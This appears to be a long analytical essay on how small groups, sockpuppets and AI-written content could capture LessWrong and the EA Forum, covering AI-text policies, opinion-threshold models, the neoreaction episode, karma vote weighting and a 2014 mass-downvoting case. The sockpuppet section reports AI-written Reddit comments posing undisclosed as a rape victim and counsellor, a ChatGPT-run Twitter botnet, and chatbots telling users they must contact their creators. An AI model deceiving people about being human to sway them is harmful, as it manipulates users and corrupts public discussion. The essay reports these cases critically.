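David Krueger's criticism is mostly about people who never try to post. He wrote on LessWrong in 2023 that some established academics look at the site and conclude "that people on LW are at the peak of 'mount stupid'", meaning very confident and very ignorant. According to Transformer, he traced this to claims that the site had endorsed without enough support, such as that AIs will be "rational agents". A professor who reacts like this won't submit a post, and so won't appear in any log. Krueger was reporting impressions from his own profession and didn't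 measure how common they are. Still, he works in both communities, and he made the criticism on LessWrong itself.

The two sides also have nearly the same complaint about each other, that newcomers haven't read the existing work. LessWrong's moderators reject newcomers who ignore earlier discussion on the site. Researchers in natural language processing, according to Transformer, have complained that newcomers to interpretability "don't meaningfully engage" with mainstream academic venues and tend to reinvent existing methods. Only LessWrong's moderators can enforce their demand on the forum, because they decide who may post there.

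Users who are rejected or restricted tend to suspect that it is because they disagree. One LessWrong user, who had to wait seven days to post the complaint, blamed a single powerful voter for punishing an unwelcome opinion. A moderator checked and found that no single voter was responsible. The moderator still called such a harsh limit after one exchange "quite bad" and promised to raise it with the team.

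The moderators' general answer is that high-quality posts against LessWrong's consensus usually do very well, while low-quality ones are badly argued or repeat old points without answering the standard replies. They concede that low-quality posts that agree with the consensus usually get mild upvotes. This double standard affects beginners, who are the most likely to write a mediocre first post.

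Their evidence for the first half of the claim is also weak. They cite Holden Karnofsky's critique of MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, which was for a long time LessWrong's most upvoted post, and Paul Christiano's later critique of Yudkowsky's views. Both show that the site doesn't bury all criticism. But Karnofsky had co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Christiano was already a leading alignment researcher, so readers had good reason to take them seriously. A better test would be how readers respond to an unknown critic who makes the same arguments.

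### Cheap posts and tired moderators

Before language models, a long and fluent post was some evidence of effort. It took far longer to write than to read, so readers could assume that the author at least thought the subject worth a day's work. One commenter on *Wholly AI-generated posts should not be allowed on the EA Forum* (2026) argued that machine-written posts reverse this, taking up readers' time without showing that the author spent any of their own.

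Some of these submissions seem to arrive because chatbots recommend the site. A LessWrong user spent 20 minutes asking several chatbots where to post this type of material, and all of them included LessWrong in their suggestions. About eight months after the first comments, Raemon reported fewer tales of awakened chatbots and an increase in plausible-looking machine-learning experiments, often from people who admitted that they weren't experts. The moderators disagreed about whether a couple of these submissions were legitimate. More recently, two new users in one week asked for help because Claude, Anthropic's model, had told them that it needed to speak to its creators.

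This also hurts honest newcomers. The EA Forum reader who started the 2026 thread wanted to read and upvote new people, but found that most long posts from new accounts were machine-written and a waste of time. Another member, who works more than 60 hours a week and often drafts ideas with a chatbot, felt increasingly alienated by the hostility to such posts. A third thought the worry was overblown because posts that are hard to assess will get little karma and few people will see them. That may be true of the homepage, but somebody has to read new posts before they have any karma, and those readers were the ones complaining.

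At least one preprint server has had the same problem. SocArXiv, which hosts social science papers, stopped taking most submissions on AI for about three months from November 2025, partly to ease the pressure on its moderators. Its director, Cohen (2026), wrote that it still accepted some empirical research on AI in society case by case.

### What the forums now allow

LessWrong first wrote a policy on AI text in March 2025. *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* barred first-time authors from using any. Established users could use it if they spent at least a minute on every 50 words, vouched for the result and avoided typical chatbot style. The moderators later admitted that they had enforced the policy fairly consistently on new users but "very inconsistently on existing users", which favoured established users, whatever the reason.

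LessWrong's current rules, which date from March 2026, require authors to put AI text in a labelled block that shows which model wrote it, according to *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*. This covers text that a person wrote and a model then substantially edited, and the reverse. Light editing, code and research help don't count. LessWrong automatically rejects a post if an AI detector gives the text outside the blocks too high a score, and this now applies to established users too. New users may use the blocks, but moderators are unlikely to approve a first post that is mostly AI text.

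The moderators' main argument is that a model's writing can't serve as testimony. When someone writes "I was surprised by this result", readers take it as a report of what that person thought. The argument would still apply if models wrote better than people.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that the rule as written seemed to cover several of his popular posts, which he had dictated and then edited with a model's help. Moderators replied that his posts were fine and that the detector had scored all of them at zero. They also offered to check other authors' posts before publication. Their footnote on the word "substantially" reads "We'll know it when we see it." Nanda's posts probably deserved to stay, but he is a well-known researcher and got a quick, public answer about an unclear rule, while an unknown author with the same habits may just see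 a rejection notice. *A Letter to the Editor*, by a newcomer who supported banning wholly machine-written posts, raised similar worries about borderline cases.

An older section on autonomous AI agents is still in force. An agent normally needs a human co-author who puts in real work and vouches for the result. The one exception is for an agent that has little-known information and good reason to think this information would substantially improve humanity's prospects.

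The EA Forum labels AI-written posts instead of rejecting them. Its May 2026 policy asked authors to disclose AI writing themselves, but careful users disclosed things they didn't need to, and some low-effort posts opened with a false assurance that the author had edited them heavily. Since 3 July 2026, the commercial detector Pangram has scanned every post, and the site labels a post as partly, mostly or almost entirely AI-written if its score is high enough. Authors can dispute a label with the moderators. Labelling leaves more of the decision to readers than rejection would, and an author whose post is mislabelled loses some readers but keeps the post up.

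### One person with many accounts

To control a forum, someone would need many accounts that seem independent and push the same views. Slop alone is only a nuisance. LessWrong has had human sockpuppets, which were tedious to run because one person had to keep up several voices, but language models can do most of that work.

A University of Zurich team tested how well AI-written comments could pass as human on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the team posted over 1,700 of these comments from more than a dozen accounts without disclosing that AI wrote them. Some accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. For some comments, a model first guessed the original poster's age, sex and politics from their posting history. The forum's moderators learned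 of the experiment only when the researchers told them, and they made it public in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (2025).

The researchers' draft, which they decided not to publish after the outcry, reported that the accounts succeeded at three to six times the human rate. Success meant receiving a "delta", the forum's mark for a changed mind, from the original poster, so it doesn't show that anyone's view stayed changed. For forum security, the more worrying result is that users never raised the suspicion that an AI was writing. The experiment did not test capture, because the accounts argued against whatever each poster believed and did not promote a shared position.

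Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, described a coordinated network of 1,140 Twitter accounts that appeared to use ChatGPT to write posts and reply to one another. They found the network because some accounts had posted the chatbot's refusal messages, so a more careful operator might have escaped detection. Schroeder, Cha, Baronchelli and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, warn of groups of AI personas with lasting identities and memories that join communities, adapt to them and create a false impression of agreement. This is a forecast based on what existing technology can do, and the paper doesn't document a community that was taken over this way.

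Limits on each account do little against many accounts acting together. Under LessWrong's default rules, 20 new accounts could together write 60 comments a day and 40 posts a week. Each account would first need one acceptable post or comment. People used to have to write those 20 pieces themselves, but a language model can now produce them in a few minutes.

### What has reached the alignment forums

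Machine-written submissions have reached LessWrong and the EA Forum in large numbers. Most of those that moderators describe come from individuals who believe what they are posting and don't have a shared political or strategic programme. The EA Forum reader also guessed from the look of the posts that bots were signing up and posting by themselves, but another user in the thread suggested that the posts might come from people misled by chatbots.

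No one has documented coordinated AI personas pushing an ideology on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum or the EA Forum. That is only mildly reassuring, because r/changemyview had no documented case either until the researchers disclosed what they had done. Staff could look for the signs that expose ordinary sockpuppets, such as shared addresses, which would remain even if every account had its own convincing style.

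For now, text detectors leave a gap in comments, which is where the Zurich accounts did all their persuading. The EA Forum doesn't label comments, and LessWrong's announcement of automatic rejection for established users covers only posts.

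## How a small committed group changes a forum's topics and norms

A group that gets past the moderators still has to win over the other members, or at least change what they talk about. Researchers use the term "committed minority" for a small group that keeps promoting its position and does not yield to the majority. Their estimates of how large such a group must be to win over the majority range from about 10 to 40 percent of the population. Neoreactionaries made up about 2 percent of respondents to LessWrong's 2014 survey, yet some members complained that neoreactionaries were taking over the conversation.

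### A model with a threshold near 10 percent

Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2011), in *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities*, modelled a population in which each person holds opinion A, opinion B or both. At every step, one random person speaks to another. The speaker voices an opinion they hold, picking one at random if they hold both. The result depends on the listener:

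- A listener who does not yet hold the opinion adds it, and now holds both.
- A listener who already holds it drops the other opinion, and so does the speaker.

Suppose Ann holds A and Ben holds B. Ann says A to Ben, who now holds both. If the next person Ben hears says A, he gives up B. If that person says B, he gives up A and holds only B again.

Everyone begins with B except a fraction p of the population, who are committed to A. They speak and listen like everyone else but never change their minds. If anyone can talk to anyone and the population is very large, the share of people who hold only B changes at this rate:

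dn_B/dt = −n_A·n_B + n_AB² + n_AB·n_B − p·n_B

Here n_A, n_B and n_AB are the shares of uncommitted people who hold only A, only B, or both. The negative terms count people who held only B and have just heard A from someone who holds only A. The positive terms count, on balance, people who held both and have gone back to only B.

A similar equation describes n_A. Setting both rates to zero gives the states in which the population can settle. One is complete agreement on A. The other is a stalemate in which most people keep B, and it requires a positive solution to this equation, where z² is the share who hold only B:

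z³ − (2 − p/2)z + p/2 + 1 = 0

There is no such solution once p exceeds 0.0979, or just under 10 percent. With 5 percent of people committed to A, the equations give a stalemate in which about 89 percent still hold only B. With 9 percent committed, about 74 percent still do. With 10 percent, B disappears. So a population could look fairly safe even when a slightly larger committed group would flip it.

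In a finite population everyone eventually adopts A, because nobody is committed to B, but how long this takes depends heavily on whether the committed minority is above the threshold. Doubling the population roughly squares the time if the minority is below the threshold, but only adds a fixed amount if it is above. In a community of thousands, a minority well below 10 percent would in practice never win everyone over.

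### An experiment with a threshold near 25 percent

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, tried something similar with real people. They recruited 194 subjects online and assigned them at random to ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, random pairs of group members looked at a picture of a face and typed a name for it at the same time. They earned money if the names matched and lost money otherwise. Subjects saw only their own and their partner's choices, and did not know the group's size. Every group soon settled on a single name.

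The researchers then added confederates who always used a different name. They ran five trials, each comparing a group in which confederates made up less than 25 percent with one in which they made up 25 to 31 percent. The larger minority won over most of its group in all five trials, while the smaller minorities all failed, including one of 21 percent. By the final round, an average of only 6 percent of the other subjects in the groups with smaller minorities were using the new name. In one trial, the minority that succeeded had just one more confederate than the one that failed.

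A quarter is a rough figure, because the study had only ten groups and none had a minority between 21 and 25 percent. The researchers also write that 25 percent "is not expected to be a universal value".

The experiment's threshold is higher mainly because its subjects changed less easily than the simulated people. In the model by Xie and colleagues, someone who holds B gives it up after hearing A twice in a row. If one person in ten is committed to A, two random speakers in a row will both be committed about once in 100 times. The experiment's subjects had longer memories. Centola and colleagues could predict 80 percent of their choices by assuming that each subject remembered roughly their last 12 pairings and used the name that would have paid best in them.

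Someone who remembers 12 pairings benefits from switching only once the new name has come up in more than half of them. If one person in ten uses the new name, the chance of that is about 1 in 20,000. If one in four does, the chance is about 1 in 70. Each person who switches makes the next switch more likely. In the researchers' simulations, shorter memories lowered the threshold, but it stayed well below half the group even when people remembered more than 100 pairings.

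When people differ in how committed they are, the threshold in this family of models varies between 10 and 40 percent, according to *The Emergence of Consensus* (2017), a review of this research.

### Why a name is not a belief

Neither threshold applies directly to beliefs for which there is evidence. In the experiment, no name was the right one for a face. The only reason to use a name was that other people used it, and anyone who held out lost money. Someone who expects a research programme to fail has reasons that do not depend on how many people agree, and can explain them to everyone on a forum at once. Xie and colleagues say that their model suits cases where people lose little by changing their minds or do so unconsciously.

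Centola and colleagues also simulated people biased towards the established name, and the minority needed to be only slightly larger to change it. But familiarity is a weaker reason to keep a position than a good argument. Both studies also left out committed members of the majority, whereas a forum usually has stubborn people on every side.

Topics and norms are conventions, like names. People learn from one another which subjects are normal to raise, which jargon to use and how harshly to reply, and it is awkward to be the only person doing it differently. A committed minority should therefore find it easier to change a forum's topics and manners than its beliefs. It may not need to convert anyone to change the topics, because thirty people who each start one thread a week can fill much of a small forum's front page.

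The number of members is also a poor guide to influence. Everyone in the model speaks equally often, but on a forum a few people write most of the comments and many write none.

### Two percent of members, and a larger share of the conversation

Neoreaction is an anti-democratic, anti-egalitarian blogging movement that developed from around 2007 to 2014. Its best-known writer is Curtis Yarvin, under the pen name Mencius Moldbug. A commenter on the LessWrong thread *NRx vs prog assumptions locating the sources of disagreement* recalled that Moldbug used to comment on Overcoming Bias, the blog LessWrong grew out of. The commenter also named three reactionary LessWrong users who had stopped commenting by 2012, so the connection between neoreaction and LessWrong is older than the arguments of 2014.

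According to *2014 Survey Results*, 29 of the 1,503 people who took that year's LessWrong survey (1.9 percent) chose "neoreactionary" from a detailed list of political labels. They were 3.6 percent of the 805 respondents who chose any label in the published list. On a shorter question, 38.9 percent called themselves social democrats, 27.7 percent liberals and 25.2 percent libertarians.

Members still complained. One wrote in 2014 that reactionaries had come to dominate unrelated conversations and influence votes far beyond their numbers. This member had enjoyed the novelty of their arrival for the first few months, but then grew tired of it. Another thought they were so loud that they drove away people worth keeping. The complaint about votes had some basis, since moderators banned one user, Eugine_Nier, for mass downvoting that summer.

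The survey and the complaints can both be accurate. Half of the respondents (749) had never written anything on the site. Suppose that 150 people (an invented figure) commented in a typical week, including all 29 neoreactionaries. If everyone commented equally often, the neoreactionaries would write 19 percent of the comments. If only ten of the 150 were neoreactionaries, but each commented three times as often as everyone else, they would still write about 18 percent. Either group could appear in almost every long thread.

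Members who were not neoreactionaries also spread the topic. A 2014 thread called *Neo-reactionaries, why are you neo-reactionary?* drew 621 comments. One commenter noticed that people who began with "I am not a neoreactionary, but..." seemed to outnumber the neoreactionaries. The commenter called the movement's ideas "catnip" for LessWrong readers and promised to write about them at most once a month. Another member upvoted a neoreactionary's answer for its clarity while disagreeing with its politics, so karma, like the comment count, would have overstated support for the movement.

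A comment in that thread, apparently by the blogger Scott Alexander, describes how this could become self-reinforcing. Someone associates LessWrong with neoreactionaries, "even though there are like ten of them here total", and comes to the site to ask about them. The discussion strengthens the association, which brings more questions. This differs from the committed-minority models, in which a minority spreads its views by converting people, because much of the attention to neoreactionaries came from people who were curious about them or opposed them.

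Readers may also have misjudged the political balance. In *Figure/Ground Illusions* (2015), Alexander wrote that people often complained about the comments on his blog, Slate Star Codex, leaning far to the right, although his survey suggested an almost even split. An even split will look right-wing to someone who reads mostly left-leaning material. Alexander admitted he could not prove that the typical survey-taker was also the typical commenter, and the same uncertainty weakens any attempt to settle the LessWrong dispute with surveys.

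People can also sympathize with some of a movement's ideas without adopting its label. Respondents to the 2014 survey rated "human biodiversity", a term that its supporters use for claims about inherited differences between racial groups, on a scale from 1 (bad) to 5 (great). The average was 2.93, close to the midpoint. Support for immigration averaged 4 and for feminism 3.67, so the readership as a whole was not reactionary. But many more than 29 people must have been at least undecided about an idea that neoreactionaries were promoting.

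### What later surveys found

The share of reactionaries did not grow. In *2022 Survey Results*, three people chose "reactionary", and six did in 2023.

| | 2014 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who took the survey | 1,503 | 186 | 558 |
| Neoreactionary or reactionary | 1.9% | 1.8% | 1.2% |
| Liberal | 27.7% | 27.3% | 32.3% |
| Libertarian | 25.2% | 33.9% | 25.2% |
| Social democrat or socialist | 38.9% | 23.1% | 28.6% |

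*The 2014 figure for neoreactionaries comes from the longer list of labels. The wording and choice of labels changed between surveys.*

Three people are too few to show a trend, and the later surveys reached far fewer members. More recently, one member argued that the community had moved slightly to the right, citing more links to right-wing writers and more distrust of government. Another replied that the share of liberals had stayed about the same, and that a rise from 15 to 20 percent right-wing over ten years would hardly need an explanation.

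These results suggest that neoreactionaries changed what LessWrong talked about for a time without changing what most members believed. They do not test the thresholds well, because many neoreactionaries moved to their own sites and so were no longer part of a committed minority on LessWrong.

The episode fails the control test for capture. No one has shown that neoreactionaries ran the site or decided what readers saw, although mass downvoting gave one user more influence than the rules intended. Neoreactionaries faced plenty of open criticism, and there is no good evidence that this criticism failed because of its conclusions rather than its merits. Members and moderators could also reverse the change, and it largely reversed on its own. The episode is better described as drift with some vote manipulation.

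### The norm against political argument

LessWrong already had a norm that should have limited these discussions. In his 2007 essay *Politics is the Mind-Killer*, Yudkowsky argued that people evolved to treat political arguments as fights in which being on the wrong side could get them killed, so they defend every argument for their own side and attack every argument for the other. He advised writers making a point about science or rationality to avoid examples from current politics, and to use Louis XVI if they needed a political example. The essay doesn't forbid political discussion, as members have often pointed out, but a stricter norm developed around its title.

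The norm is meant to prevent two problems. Existing members reason worse when the subject is political, and political threads attract people who mainly want a political fight and who bring the habits of other sites with them. The second problem matters more for capture because it can change the membership. If newcomers see mostly one side's politics, those who agree are more likely to stay. After a few years the forum leans that way, even if nobody planned it.

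Critics object that the norm can protect fringe views from rebuttal. Suppose someone adds a remark about the failures of democracy to a thread on decision theory. A full reply would turn the thread to politics, so the person who replies seems to break the norm more than the person who made the remark. Readers then see the claim without the best case against it. One participant in the 2014 thread argued that because neoreaction was new, someone had to refute it if it was bad. Another thought it deserved no more attention than creationism.

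In his comment, Alexander asked people to take the subject to his blog's open threads or to a neoreactionary blog. That would have kept LessWrong on topic, but anyone who went to the neoreactionary blog would have encountered the ideas among their supporters.

The objection is reasonable, but it supports consistent enforcement as much as open debate. If moderators remove the original remark as well as the replies, nobody gets to make a claim that others can't answer. The 621 comments also show that LessWrong let people answer neoreactionaries when a thread was explicitly about them. The norm seems most likely to protect fringe views when they appear as asides, which moderators often overlook.

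It also works badly for subjects that become political after a forum has adopted them. LessWrong, for example, could hardly stop discussing AI just because politicians had started to disagree about it.

### The dispute over Wikipedia

The argument about LessWrong's ties to neoreaction later spread to Wikipedia. *Reliable sources the story of David Gerard*, an article on the EA Forum, examines the editing of David Gerard, a Wikipedia administrator and critic of the rationalist community who had also commented on LessWrong. Its author alleges that Gerard worked to link rationalists and neoreactionaries in people's minds, although they were separate groups that did not much like each other. According to the article, Gerard relied partly on a single sentence from the technology site TechCrunch, which mentioned that neoreactionaries occasionally turned up on tech forums.

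Wikipedia editors can give a sentence like that more weight than LessWrong's own surveys, because they prefer what established outlets publish to what a site publishes about itself. The article also criticises how editors decide which outlets to trust. It describes three short discussions about one conservative newspaper, in which about a dozen editors took part and most gave opinions without supporting them.

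One reader praised the work but replied that the article understated the link. Evidence for this view includes Moldbug's early comments and More Right, a neoreactionary site founded by a former MIRI employee and some friends. Its name is an obvious pun on LessWrong. Gerard wrote in the 2014 thread that for a long time LessWrong was the only place to read this material outside the movement's own few blogs. Another participant, who disliked the ideas, had seen them almost nowhere else and thought LessWrong gave a false impression of their importance.

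Much of the disagreement comes from using two different measures. One LessWrong member imagined a society with 10 neoreactionaries and 10,000 liberals, in which 5 of the neoreactionaries and 500 of the liberals read LessWrong. The site would be important to the movement because half of all neoreactionaries would read it, but they would make up only about 1 percent of its readers. Gerard's critics emphasise the 1 percent, and people who see a strong link emphasise the half.

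None of this amounts to capture of LessWrong, because Gerard's edits could affect how outsiders saw the forum but gave him no power over what it showed or permitted. Other Wikipedia editors could also challenge or undo them. Wikipedia's public edit history shows what Gerard changed, but it is weaker evidence of what he meant to achieve. The edits would most likely affect LessWrong itself by changing who joined. A reputation for reactionary politics may attract reactionaries and put off others, whether or not the reputation is accurate.

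### The argument over Manifest

A similar dispute reached the EA Forum after Manifest 2024, a festival at Lightcone's venue in Berkeley about prediction markets, where people bet on future events. *My experience at the recently controversial conference/festival on prediction markets*, by an attendee, reports that the organisers had picked several very controversial speakers, who drew a significant number of people mainly interested in the controversial subjects, above all eugenics.

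The attendee describes people carefully testing how open each new acquaintance was to racially inflammatory topics and whether they were "one of us", using euphemisms that kept changing. If this is accurate, it shows how a minority can find allies without arguing for its position in public, and how inviting a handful of speakers can change the mix of people at an event. But this is one person's impression, and the attendee also noted that fairly few effective altruists were there, so it is weak evidence about the EA Forum's own users.

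Critics of the event blamed tolerance of racist ideas. *EA should unequivocally condemn race science* gives the main practical argument for this view. People cannot investigate every movement they come across, so they use quick tests, and one of the easiest is whether members seem to tolerate race science. The author would have dismissed effective altruism on those grounds if they had known at the start how many people in it seemed to tolerate or support such ideas. They are sure that many potential contributors did so, "although we'll obviously never hear from them". On this account, a forum that admits every view still loses people, especially those insulted by some of the views.

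The opposite diagnosis is that pressure to exclude heterodox ideas does more damage than the ideas themselves. In an earlier case, an effective altruism group in Munich planned a talk by Robin Hanson, the economist who co-founded Overcoming Bias, but its organisers voted to cancel it. *Some thoughts on the EA Munich Robin Hanson incident* argues that groups looking for good ideas should generally choose speakers for their best ideas rather than their most controversial or misguided ones. It also calls a critical Slate article about Hanson uncharitable, but it defends a small group's right to turn down a speaker whom most of its members don't want. Manifest is an intermediate case because it was much larger than a local group but was still a private event whose organisers could invite whom they liked.

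LessWrong members argued about whether the site should host discussion of *The Bell Curve*, a 1994 book about intelligence that includes claims about race. Opponents of excluding it said that if a forum avoids whatever offends its critics, those critics decide what it may discuss and can keep adding subjects. They also worried that people who learn to leave out relevant facts on one subject will start doing it on others. Supporters of exclusion replied that a forum can openly declare a subject off limits without making false claims about it, and that readers can find discussion of it elsewhere.

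For a forum about AI alignment, the second position is stronger when the subject is race and intelligence, because almost no argument about AI depends on it. The position would be much weaker if people asked the forum to avoid a claim about AI because it was offensive or embarrassing, since members would then lose arguments they needed for their main work.

Neither diagnosis shows that a faction has captured the EA Forum. In the 2024 survey of effective altruists, about 70 percent placed themselves on the left and 4.5 percent on the right, so people with right-wing views could not win many votes by numbers alone. The left-leaning majority could in principle vote down heterodox posts whatever their quality, but its politics are not evidence that it does. The forum has posts on both sides of the speaker disputes. Manifest's organisers controlled their own list of speakers, but this gave them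 no control over the forum.

The merit test is harder to apply because both sides worry about people who leave no trace, like the academics who never post on LessWrong. Researchers could interview people who looked at the forum and decided not to join, and survey members anonymously about what they chose not to post.

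## How votes let a few users decide what is seen

A small group can influence what people read on a forum without persuading anyone, if it casts enough of the votes or its votes count for more. LessWrong and the EA Forum give some users' votes more weight as a reward for past contributions.

### How karma becomes voting power

Users of LessWrong and the EA Forum can click once for a normal vote or hold the button down for a strong vote. Each vote's weight depends on the voter's karma, and both sites use the weights listed in LessWrong's *Vote Strength*.

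| Voter's karma | Normal vote | Strong vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 250 | 1 | 4 |
| 500 | 1 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 6 |
| 2,500 | 2 | 7 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 8 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 9 |
| 25,000 | 2 | 10 |
| 50,000 | 2 | 11 |
| 75,000 | 2 | 12 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13 |
| 175,000 | 2 | 14 |
| 250,000 | 2 | 15 |
| 500,000 | 2 | 16 |

The first increases in vote strength take little karma, and later ones take far more. A user with 1,000 karma has a strong vote worth six times a newcomer's, but needs 75,000 karma to double it. The gap between newcomers and regulars is therefore larger than the gap between regulars and the most famous members. *Revisiting the karma system* argues that its author's strong vote, worth 5 points after fewer than a dozen top-level posts on the EA Forum, was already far too powerful. A commenter on *Eliminate or adjust strong upvotes to improve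 the forum* objected to insiders having 16 times the power of outsiders, but another user pointed out that nobody on the EA Forum had even 25,000 karma, so the strongest vote at the time was worth 9 points.

Critics also worry about a feedback loop in which high-karma members who share a view upvote people who agree with them, and those people gain voting power. The effect is weak among regulars, since someone with 10,000 karma needs another 15,000 to gain one point of voting power. It is stronger among newcomers, who go from 1 point to 5 with their first 500 karma and depend on existing members' upvotes to earn it.

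Since 2022, both sites have let readers vote on whether they agree with a comment, separately from the ordinary vote on whether it is worth reading. Agreement votes don't affect a comment's visibility or its author's karma, but they still carry the voter's weight. Shortly after the launch, one user saw a comment with an agreement score of −10 from a single vote.

### How a vote moves a post

*How ranking works* (2013) gives the full formula of Hacker News, whose method LessWrong borrowed for its homepage list:

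score = (votes − 1)^0.8 / (age in hours + 2)^1.8 × penalties

With these constants, a day-old story needs about 130 times as many votes as an hour-old one to rank equally. The penalties push down certain stories, so the one with the highest raw score often isn't at the top of the page.

Hacker News's ranking formula counts votes, while LessWrong's uses karma, so a strong vote on LessWrong moves a post further than a normal one. At any given age, a post's score is proportional to its karma, so one 9-point vote nearly triples the score of a new post with 5 points but adds only 9 percent to the score of a post with 100. If the formula's constants are 2 hours and 1.5, a one-hour-old post that jumps from 5 points to 14 stays above its old score until it is almost four hours old. By then, more people will have seen it, and some will have voted.

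The recommendation service that picks half of LessWrong's default list uses votes, clicks and whether people read as far as the comments, according to *Enriched tab is now the default LW Frontpage experience for logged-in users*. A few strong votes probably have less effect on that half. But LessWrong's developers don't know exactly how the service chooses posts, whereas anyone can work out how a vote affects the other half.

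### Eleven voters deep in a thread

Eleven people might vote on the author's latest reply in a LessWrong argument that is already four replies deep. Eight newcomers with less than 10 karma each find the reply convincing, but three regulars with just over 10,000 karma each do not.

Not counting the author's own vote, the reply ends up at +2 if everyone votes normally, because the newcomers add 8 points and the regulars take away 6. If everyone votes strongly, the newcomers still add only 8 points but the regulars take away 27, so the reply ends up at −19 even though eight of the eleven voters upvoted it.

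Twenty-seven newcomers would have to vote the other way to cancel those three strong votes. That many might vote on a popular post, but rarely on a fourth-level reply. The author sees −19 and may well conclude that LessWrong has rejected the argument.

The score can also trigger one of LessWrong's automatic limits on writing. If the author's other 19 recent contributions add up to +15, this reply brings the total to −4. With three downvoters, that is low enough to limit the author to one comment an hour.

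A user's influence depends a lot on how freely they use strong votes. One LessWrong member whose strong vote was worth 10 points rarely used it on comments because it felt so large, which leaves more influence to people who are less restrained. A user with 100 karma who always votes strongly has more effect per vote than a user with 1,000 karma who never does.

### The effect of one arbitrary vote

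Early votes also influence later voters. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor tested this in *Social influence bias* (2013) on an unnamed news site similar to Reddit. Between December 2010 and May 2011, they randomly assigned 101,281 new comments to three groups. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Science Shows How Reddit Users Are Like Sheep*, 4,049 comments got one upvote as soon as they appeared, 1,942 got one downvote, and the other 95,290 got no added vote. Ordinary users then gave the comments 308,515 ratings, or about three each, so most comments had few voters, as replies deep in a thread do.

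The first person to see an upvoted comment was 32 percent more likely to upvote it than if the researchers had left it alone. This increase is relative, so if one reader in 20 would normally have upvoted the comment, about one in 15 now would. The upvoted comments ended up with scores 25 percent higher on average, and MIT News reports that they were 30 percent more likely to reach a very high score. Because the researchers chose which comments to upvote at random, differences in quality can't explain these results.

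The downvoted comments attracted more downvotes, but also more upvotes from people who seemed to be correcting an unfair score. The two effects roughly cancelled out.

Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, writes that the researchers found little sign that an early upvote simply attracts more voters who are already inclined to upvote. The artificial votes did bring in more voters, but they also changed how the same kinds of people voted, so at least part of the effect was a change of opinion.

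Upvotes led to more upvotes on politics, business, and culture and society, but not on economics, IT, general news or entertainment. Matthew Jackson, a Stanford economist who was not involved in the study, wondered whether the subjectivity or emotional content of a topic explained the difference. If so, LessWrong's arguments about AI strategy would be more vulnerable than its technical posts. Duncan Watts, who did earlier research on social influence, asked whether the positive bias was specific to this site, where people may have been inclined to upvote anyway.

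A later experiment on Reddit suggests that readers don't always correct downvotes. Pacific Standard's *The Impressive Power of an Upvote on Reddit* reports that one random upvote raised a post's score by 11 percent four days later, while one downvote lowered it by 5 percent and nearly halved its chance of reaching a very high score. Ranking may explain the difference, because a downvoted post soon drops out of sight and people can't correct an unfair downvote on a post they don't see.

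Both experiments used votes worth one point. On LessWrong, the first vote could be worth 9, and nobody has measured whether people follow a larger number more readily. Even if early votes didn't influence later voters, ranking would make them count for more than late ones. The experiments suggest that people's reactions to early votes add to this effect, at least for upvotes.

### Eugine_Nier and the "weeding" of LessWrong

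In 2014 every vote on LessWrong was worth one point, but one person still did a lot of damage with downvotes. A user called Jiro asked Trike, the company that maintained the software, to look into a wave of downvotes. A developer found that one account had downvoted over half of Jiro's comments, hundreds in all. The next-largest downvoter had cast only 15.

That June, Kaj_Sotala, in *[meta] Policy for dealing with users suspected/guilty of mass-downvote harassment?*, published the developer's report without the names and asked members what to do. Kaj_Sotala was a moderator only because someone had given moderator powers to the ten users with the most karma so that they could delete spam, and no policy covered anything else. The developer listed five options, from asking the voter for an explanation to banning them. One was to restore Jiro's lost karma, but this would not have corrected the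 ranking of the individual comments.

The voting data showed that the same account, Eugine_Nier, was also by far the biggest downvoter of at least six other users. In one case it had cast 26 times as many downvotes as the next-biggest downvoter. Eugine_Nier didn't answer Kaj_Sotala's first message but admitted the downvoting in reply to a second. He said that the karma system was failing to keep out weak material, and that he was "weeding" out users who did not seem rational enough to him.

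LessWrong already limited each user's total downvotes to four times their karma, which held back newcomers but hardly affected prolific regulars. Another member said Eugine_Nier had more than 9,000 karma, enough for over 36,000 downvotes.

Several targets said the downvotes came after they had argued about subjects such as race, feminism or gay rights. Surveys of members' politics can't detect this kind of influence, because one person was enough to exert it. A newer user, Ander, reported losing about half their karma after a comment supporting the evidence for global warming, and said that people at LessWrong meetups had stopped posting after similar experiences. One target was more than 80 percent confident that mass downvoting had driven at least a few people away. These are anecdotes, but the people most affected were the least likely to stay and complain.

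Kaj_Sotala banned Eugine_Nier on 3 July 2014. The ban stopped him from posting, but the software still let him vote. The developers fixed this by 24 July.

Members disagreed about whether he should have been barred from posting as well as voting. One of his targets called the ban retribution rather than a remedy, because it silenced someone who had written dozens of insightful comments and at first left his votes in place. This member wanted instead to expose him publicly and take away his downvotes. Others worried about silencing a person whose politics they disliked. Supporters of the ban answered that he had tried to drive people off the site and so could not be trusted as a participant, and that a ban would deter others.

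Removing only a user's ability to vote ends the manipulation without removing any arguments, so nobody can plausibly call it censorship. But it works only if the person doesn't open new accounts, and Eugine_Nier did. Moderators identified Azathoth123, Voiceofra and The_Lion, among others, as his accounts. Members noticed that he collected karma by posting popular quotations, then used it to downvote. Upvoting required no karma, so he could use sockpuppets to raise his own scores. One member reported that at least 20 people tried to vote down one of his posts, and that sockpuppets restored about 20 points.

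The downvoting continued for more than two years after the ban. *Do you want to be like Kuro5hin?* (Dentin, 2016) described four harmless-looking comments that each had a score of −10, apparently because they were in a thread started by a user whom Eugine_Nier disliked. Dentin had lost 15 karma for joining that discussion and was ready to leave the site. Another member offered to post comments for people who were short of karma. A volunteer working on the software replied that one of three useful changes was live, another was nearly ready and the third didn't exist yet.

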